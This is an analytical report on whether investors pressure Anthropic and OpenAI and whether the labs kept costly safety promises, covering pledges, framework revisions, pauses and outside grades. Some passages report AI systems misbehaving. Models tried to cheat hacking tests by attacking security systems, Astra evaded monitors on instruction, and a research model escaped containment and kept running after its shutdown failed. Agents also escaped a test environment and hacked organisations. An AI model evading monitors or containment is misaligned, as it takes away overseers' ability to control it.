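Seven technology companies paid $26 billion for Anthropic shares alongside the November listing: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC's investment arm. Five of them already supplied Anthropic, directly or through partners. All seven received non-voting Class N shares, which belong mainly to "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's amended prospectus, *S-1/A-1*.

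Part of the sale reduced suppliers' influence over Anthropic, even though it increased their ownership. Google's $10 billion purchase halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from it, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards money it had promised to invest as Anthropic deployed its chips. Anthropic now has that $12.5 billion, so it no longer has to meet conditions to receive it. Zinner points out that the remaining contractual rights aren't evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

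### Illustration: what a three-month delay might cost

Suppose Anthropic had held back a model for safety reasons and lost all its revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz cited revenue of $16.8 billion after 45% growth, and $131 billion on hand. The amended filing has slightly higher figures.

| | Early figures | Amended filing |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion | $17.0 billion |
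| Growth on the previous quarter | 45% | 47% |
| Revenue lost if growth had been zero | $5.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131 billion | $131.9 billion |
| Lost revenue as a share of that money | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The calculation assumes that Anthropic catches up as soon as the delay ends, which makes the cost look small. If its growth resumed three months late instead, revenue would be lower in every later quarter too. Assuming growth of 20% a quarter after the third quarter, an invented but fairly cautious figure, Anthropic would lose about $17.8 billion over the first year.

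Anthropic's costs wouldn't fall to match the lost revenue. In the third quarter, it had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. With the same expenses and no growth, the loss would have been about $5.9 billion. Anthropic would owe its computing bills with or without a delay, so most of the lost revenue would come out of its reserves.

A delay could also postpone Google's funding. One quarter without growth would have lowered Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months by roughly 15%. The targets are secret, so it is unknown whether Anthropic would have missed one. The last row below shows the case in which Anthropic missed a target and Google deferred the full $10 billion it still had to provide after the listing.

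| What the delay affects | Shortfall in the first year | Share of $131.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter's growth | $5.4 billion | 4% |
| One quarter's growth, and then growth resumes three months late | $17.8 billion | 13% |
| The same, and Google defers $10 billion | $27.8 billion | 21% |

Google might pay the deferred money later, so it is not necessarily lost. Anthropic could also save some money by dropping short-term computing contracts, which it says cost much more than its long-term ones. But the table leaves out customers who switch to a rival permanently.

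### Could Anthropic resist its funders?

Anthropic's reserves are the best reason to think it could. Including the roughly $117 billion it kept from its share sales would raise the money in the illustration to about $249 billion and reduce the worst case in the table to about 11%.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a lab can survive a temporary disadvantage. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth partly to customers disliking several of its recent models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Its revenue still grew by almost half in those three months, though customers might be less forgiving of a company with no new model at all.

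Amazon and Google can't use their non-voting shares to replace a director who delays a model, but their contracts would give them influence even if they owned no shares.

Having several rival funders also helps a lab resist pressure from any one of them. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages the chips as a single pool, so a supplier that made an unreasonable demand would risk losing future business to a competitor. But the suppliers all earn more when Anthropic grows quickly, and competition among them does little to weaken their shared preference for fast growth. Replacing one of the biggest suppliers would also take time while computing is scarce.

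Some investors and suppliers may have conflicting interests in how fast a lab moves. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, but its Gemini models also compete with Claude. A delay at Anthropic would reduce the value of Google's stake in the company and might bring Gemini new customers. It isn't obvious which effect Google's managers would care about more.

Suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Sean estimates that Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. Anthropic should also become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the industry had made "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all this financing. A supplier that cut Anthropic off over a three-month delay would endanger its own revenue,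 so it would probably prefer to renegotiate.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED published a message to staff in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a candid account of soft pressure from investors. He said that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

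Amodei distinguished taking Gulf money from building large data centres in the Gulf. He considered the data centres dangerous because they could give authoritarian governments control of powerful AI. He wanted investors with a purely financial role, but recognised that the prospect of their money in later rounds could give them some soft power and make other requests harder to refuse. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse any that investors made. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September.

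In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds, but the memo shows that it later relaxed its position on whose money it would take because Amodei thought it needed capital. This change supports the argument that competition can weaken a company's principles. The memo doesn't show that a Gulf investor asked for anything in return, however, and choosing an investor is a different decision from releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic also needs any one government's fund less now that it can raise more than $100 billion from the stock market.

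### Has a funder changed a safety decision?

The closest known case involves Microsoft. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that used the then-unreleased GPT-4, without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied the account and later confirmed it.

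Microsoft's bypassing of a safety check in this case is serious, but it doesn't seem to have done so by threatening to withhold money. It already had the model and could put it into its own product. OpenAI's ability to keep a promise to test models before release therefore depends on its control over partners that receive them early.

| Claim | Evidence at OpenAI | Evidence at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
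| Funders have leverage | Strong: OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and SoftBank could halve its investment | Strong: the published contracts tie money to revenue and computing capacity |
| Funders have used it | Strong for corporate structure: investors made money conditional on restructuring, and Microsoft pressed for Altman's return in 2023 | Weak: funders negotiated favourable terms, but the contracts don't record any later threat |
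| It changed a safety decision | Limited: Microsoft skipped a joint review, but no threat to OpenAI is known | None in the published contracts |

The gaps in the last row are hard to interpret because a funder could apply pressure in a private call, and a company that expected pressure might give way before any was applied. Internal records of a delayed release would be much better evidence, especially if they showed executives discussing a revenue target or a supplier's reaction. California's attorney general could request such records from OpenAI, and Anthropic's trustees could ask their directors to look for them.

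Anthropic could also reduce the incentive directly by negotiating a safety exception with Google. Under it, if the board delayed a model because of a documented danger, the affected months would not count towards the revenue target. Google would need some protection against abuse, such as an outside evaluator's confirmation of the danger. Google would give up only the right to pay later, and it owns enough of Anthropic to lose a great deal from a disaster. Boards that follow Sharma's advice to estimate the cost of a delay before each launch could check their funding conditions at the same time.

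## Have the companies kept costly safety promises?

A safety promise tests a company only when keeping it is expensive, such as when it means delaying a finished model or turning away a large customer. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies commonly promise to halt development if safeguards aren't ready, but also say they will revise their policies over time. A company can therefore change a promise before it has to keep or break it.

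### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over the next four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

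That summer OpenAI told US senators that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence. Company-wide safety work could include much more ordinary tasks, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, which OpenAI would have had to pay for anyway.

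The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing that OpenAI had already secured. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, used 100 in the first year, and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 4,000 units over the four years. The pledge would require 20 of them, or 0.5%, whereas a fifth of each year's computing would total 800.

If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke its promise as the team understood it, then rewrote it to be easier to keep. The four years don't end until July 2027, but the announcement set no yearly amounts and named nobody to check compliance. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models added about 20% to the cost of running them. That figure is unrelated to the pledge, because it covers monitoring rather than long-term research.

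### The departures of 2024

Many other safety researchers left OpenAI that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune in August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI had gone. In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

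A resignation doesn't by itself show that a company broke a promise, because people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to it. Leike's account deserves more weight on the computing pledge, because he ran the team that was supposed to receive the computing power.

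A similar dispute arose in 2026 over the staff who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company can reassign these staff without changing its written safety framework, so outsiders would learn more from regular reports on how many people do this work and what they have the authority to stop.

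### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. These limits did not depend on what other companies did.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added a clause on "marginal risk", the extra danger its model would create if someone else had already released a similar one. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

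The reasoning is sound in a simple case. Suppose a rival's safeguards block 50% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's block 95%. Attackers will mostly use the rival's model, so lowering OpenAI's rate to 60% might add little danger while letting more legitimate security researchers do their work. But a government might later force the rival to withdraw its model, and attackers would then move to OpenAI's model, with its weakened safeguards. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the most careless developer.

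In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the 2025 version clearer and better organised than the original, and welcomed its attention to models that act against their developers' wishes during internal use. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI rewrote its promise so that a rival's recklessness could make safeguards unnecessary, but it isn't known to have used the new clause. When it released Astra in September 2026, it argued instead that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

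Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier, in its October 2024 policy. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below it. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could build those safeguards. The promise did not depend on anyone else pausing, which set Anthropic apart from its rivals.

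Anthropic kept an expensive part of the policy in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give meaningful help to people trying to build biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the stricter level 3 safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needed them. Yet eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access who set out to steal the model. Later versions of the policy had also dropped a 2023 promise to define level 4 before training any level 3 model.

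Some other changes look more like ordinary administrative adjustments. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between routine evaluations and disclosed that it had once finished a set of tests three days late.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. Anthropic separated the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on.

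Anthropic's other reasons were that some of the security the highest levels seemed to require might be impossible for any company without government help, and that the science of testing models had turned out to be less clear-cut than the policy assumed. It replaced the old promise with regular Risk Reports, outside review of some of them, and a public list of safety goals.

These additions are useful, as is the requirement for the board and the Trust to approve some Risk Reports. But they mostly inform people about a risk, whereas the promise to pause would have limited it. Anthropic rewrote that promise before having to decide whether to keep it. Kaplan's argument could also have been raised in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having several competitors.

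Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed. That is true of its general aim but not of the specific promise, which critics could once have held Anthropic to even if every rival kept going.

### Late and missing safety reports

Google promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish a report on the capabilities and risks of every significant new model it released publicly. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish a safety report until April 16, and that first report was only six pages. Google said the release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the report when the model became generally available.

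But members of the public could already use the model, and those who did faced whatever risks it carried. Google kept its promise late, under a definition of "release" that it gave afterwards. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. It released a draft that month, but the draft applied only to future models. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that deadline, and finally published one on August 20, about three months late.

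xAI missed its own deadline for the framework and meanwhile released Grok 4, its most powerful model, on July 9 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results until six weeks after the release.

OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying in April 2025 that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. This may have been reasonable, since OpenAI already sold more capable models, but here too the company decided for itself which models its promise covered.

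Publishing reports is among the easiest promises on this list to keep, because a company that has tested a model properly already has most of the material. A long delay therefore suggests either that the testing was unfinished at release or that nobody senior cared much about the deadline.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

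OpenAI paused only the Astra projects that fell short of its new security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score) for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

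OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had "specified" the necessary safeguards, and it had specified new ones by the time of the formal rating, so on that reading it complied. But it had suspected since August 7 that Astra might be Critical, and it continued some of the training while still working out the new requirements. A cautious reader of the framework would probably have expected a complete stop. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks but didn't give its dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came after the August 7 finding and how much was a response to the July attack on Hugging Face.

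The delay did produce better safeguards. OpenAI tested models on very hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it had mostly evaded the monitors when instructed to.

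A second pause followed an accident on September 20, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it.

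OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned to start a new one. This pause was broader than the one in August, and no published threshold had required it. It came 23 days after OpenAI had decided that its training environments were secure enough to restart the large run.

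*OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState at the end of September, reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Giving up a model that was nearly ready to sell would be more expensive restraint than either pause, but how much OpenAI gave up would depend on how close the model was to release and whether a similar one soon replaced it.

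On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* drew on some of these lessons to propose that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called safety cases of that quality an aspiration for now.

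OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the company's rules of November 18, which cover a model from research through internal use to public release. Frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). These promises are unusually precise, and an outside tester could time the 35-second halt.

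The pauses set OpenAI back but apparently did not weaken its market position. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure, but Mowshowitz noted that Astra still impressed customers. A leading company could evidently manage a pause of a few weeks, which weakens the argument that nobody can slow down alone. The case for a six-month pause would need other evidence.

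Anthropic did not pause that summer. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that made OpenAI stop, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Anthropic later admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, as TechSpot notes. Critics could have asked whether the 2023 policy obliged Anthropic to stop training after that incident, but there is little reason to ask this under the 2026 policy. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most forms of slowing down unless the whole industry does the same, although it would let outside evaluators work inside the company.

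### Models that few people could use

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so they could repair their systems first.

Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision, so the decision is evidence of restraint but not of a promise kept. The net cost is hard to estimate because the restriction presumably lost Anthropic some sales but also brought publicity and close relationships with large customers.

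OpenAI restricted Astra differently, releasing the model but holding back its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A small group of testers received these abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) adds that the model was initially limited to businesses. These limits did follow from a promise, since OpenAI's framework required strong protection against misuse before release.

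Restricting a model can also do harm. OpenAI accepted that its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Limiting access also does not reduce dangers inside the lab, where both of OpenAI's escapes began.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic barred the US Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and in late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can also keep a firm out of other contractors' military work.

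The department argued that elected officials and the law, not the company that sells a tool, should decide how the armed forces use it. Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The department's position has some force, since few people would want a private company to be able to veto military operations. But a supplier may normally refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, and the government can buy from another company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours.

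Anthropic challenged the measures in court, but the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on September 3, after a court ruling in August, Semafor reported. By then Anthropic had accepted about six months of exclusion to keep its limits. Its defence contract was worth up to $200 million, which was small compared with its later revenue, but in February it could not have known how many other customers the label would drive away.

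This is the clearest case of one of the five companies keeping a costly promise under direct pressure. But the promise was narrower than some earlier ones. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and had gradually reversed that position since 2024. They also criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

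The dispute also provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model. Its leaders, staff and many customers supported the limits on surveillance and weapons, so the founders did not have to overrule anyone whose goodwill they needed. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey of the companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in each area and explained their grades in writing. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode.

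The table gives the grades for the five companies that this comparison covers, from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- | B- | D |
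| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | D | F |

The companies did worst on "existential safety", which concerns whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. They urged Anthropic to reverse its 2026 revision, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

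The grades are more useful for comparing companies with very different scores than for ranking those with similar scores. Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28. If the score is a simple average across seven reviewers, the gap would disappear if three of them had marked Anthropic one full grade lower. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Each reviewer also chose how much weight to give different evidence.

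Several reviewers have argued publicly that AI poses an existential risk, and one leads a group that lobbies for regulation. A panel less worried about extreme risks might have graded existential safety more generously, though that doesn't make these grades wrong. Companies that publish a lot also give reviewers more to praise. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

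The index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Its grades therefore reflect Anthropic's February revision and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but not the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses or the release of Astra. Counting those later events might have raised or lowered OpenAI's grade.

### Is a revised promise learning or erosion?

Companies have a good defence for changing their frameworks. They wrote the first ones in 2023, before anybody had built a model with most of the capabilities they covered, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. Axios reports that OpenAI made this point in August 2026 when it announced that it was rewriting its framework. If companies could never correct their promises, they would also have a reason to make only vague ones.

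A company can describe almost any retreat from a safety promise as a lesson learned. Four questions help distinguish real learning from retreat. Did the company give notice before the change took effect? Did it publish a reason? Did the change come just as the old rule was starting to constrain the company? Did someone who would not gain from a looser rule approve it? Timing matters most, because a company that has really learned something should be willing to change a rule when nothing is at stake, and should sometimes make its rules stricter.

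| Question | OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Anthropic's change to its pause promise, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there notice? | Little: OpenAI published the new framework as it adopted it, but must announce any use of the clause | Little: Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect |
| Was there a published reason? | Yes: strict safeguards achieve less when a rival has none | Yes: pausing alone would not stop rivals, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards |
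| Was the old rule starting to bind? | Partly: OpenAI expected more dangerous models soon, but no rival had triggered the clause | Yes: Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below the next thresholds |
| Who approved it? | Presumably the chief executive or his designate, who makes the final decisions under the framework | The board, which had to consult the Trust first |

OpenAI's revision is a mixed case. The clause loosened the company's promise, but its conditions would make any use of it visible. More than a year later, OpenAI accepted a delay to Astra without invoking the clause. The revision's greatest weakness is that the executive who would benefit from a faster release probably also approved the looser rule.

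Anthropic's revision had better approval on paper, but the directors the Trust had chosen were not yet a majority of the board, and the trustees were consulted but had no veto. The timing is a bigger problem, because the promise to pause when safeguards fall behind was about to matter for the first time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, it acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out the next level of danger. It then replaced the promise with one that depends partly on its own view of who is ahead in AI development.

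Anthropic may have been right that its old pause commitment was unrealistic. But it reached that conclusion at a convenient time, after benefiting for more than two years from the trust the commitment earned. The change seems better described as erosion, even though the new reporting rules are an improvement.

Companies could make honest revisions easier to recognise by publishing a looser rule at least 90 days before it takes effect and applying it only to models whose training starts after that. Stricter rules could apply at once. Companies could still correct mistakes, but they could no longer loosen a rule to suit a model already waiting for release.
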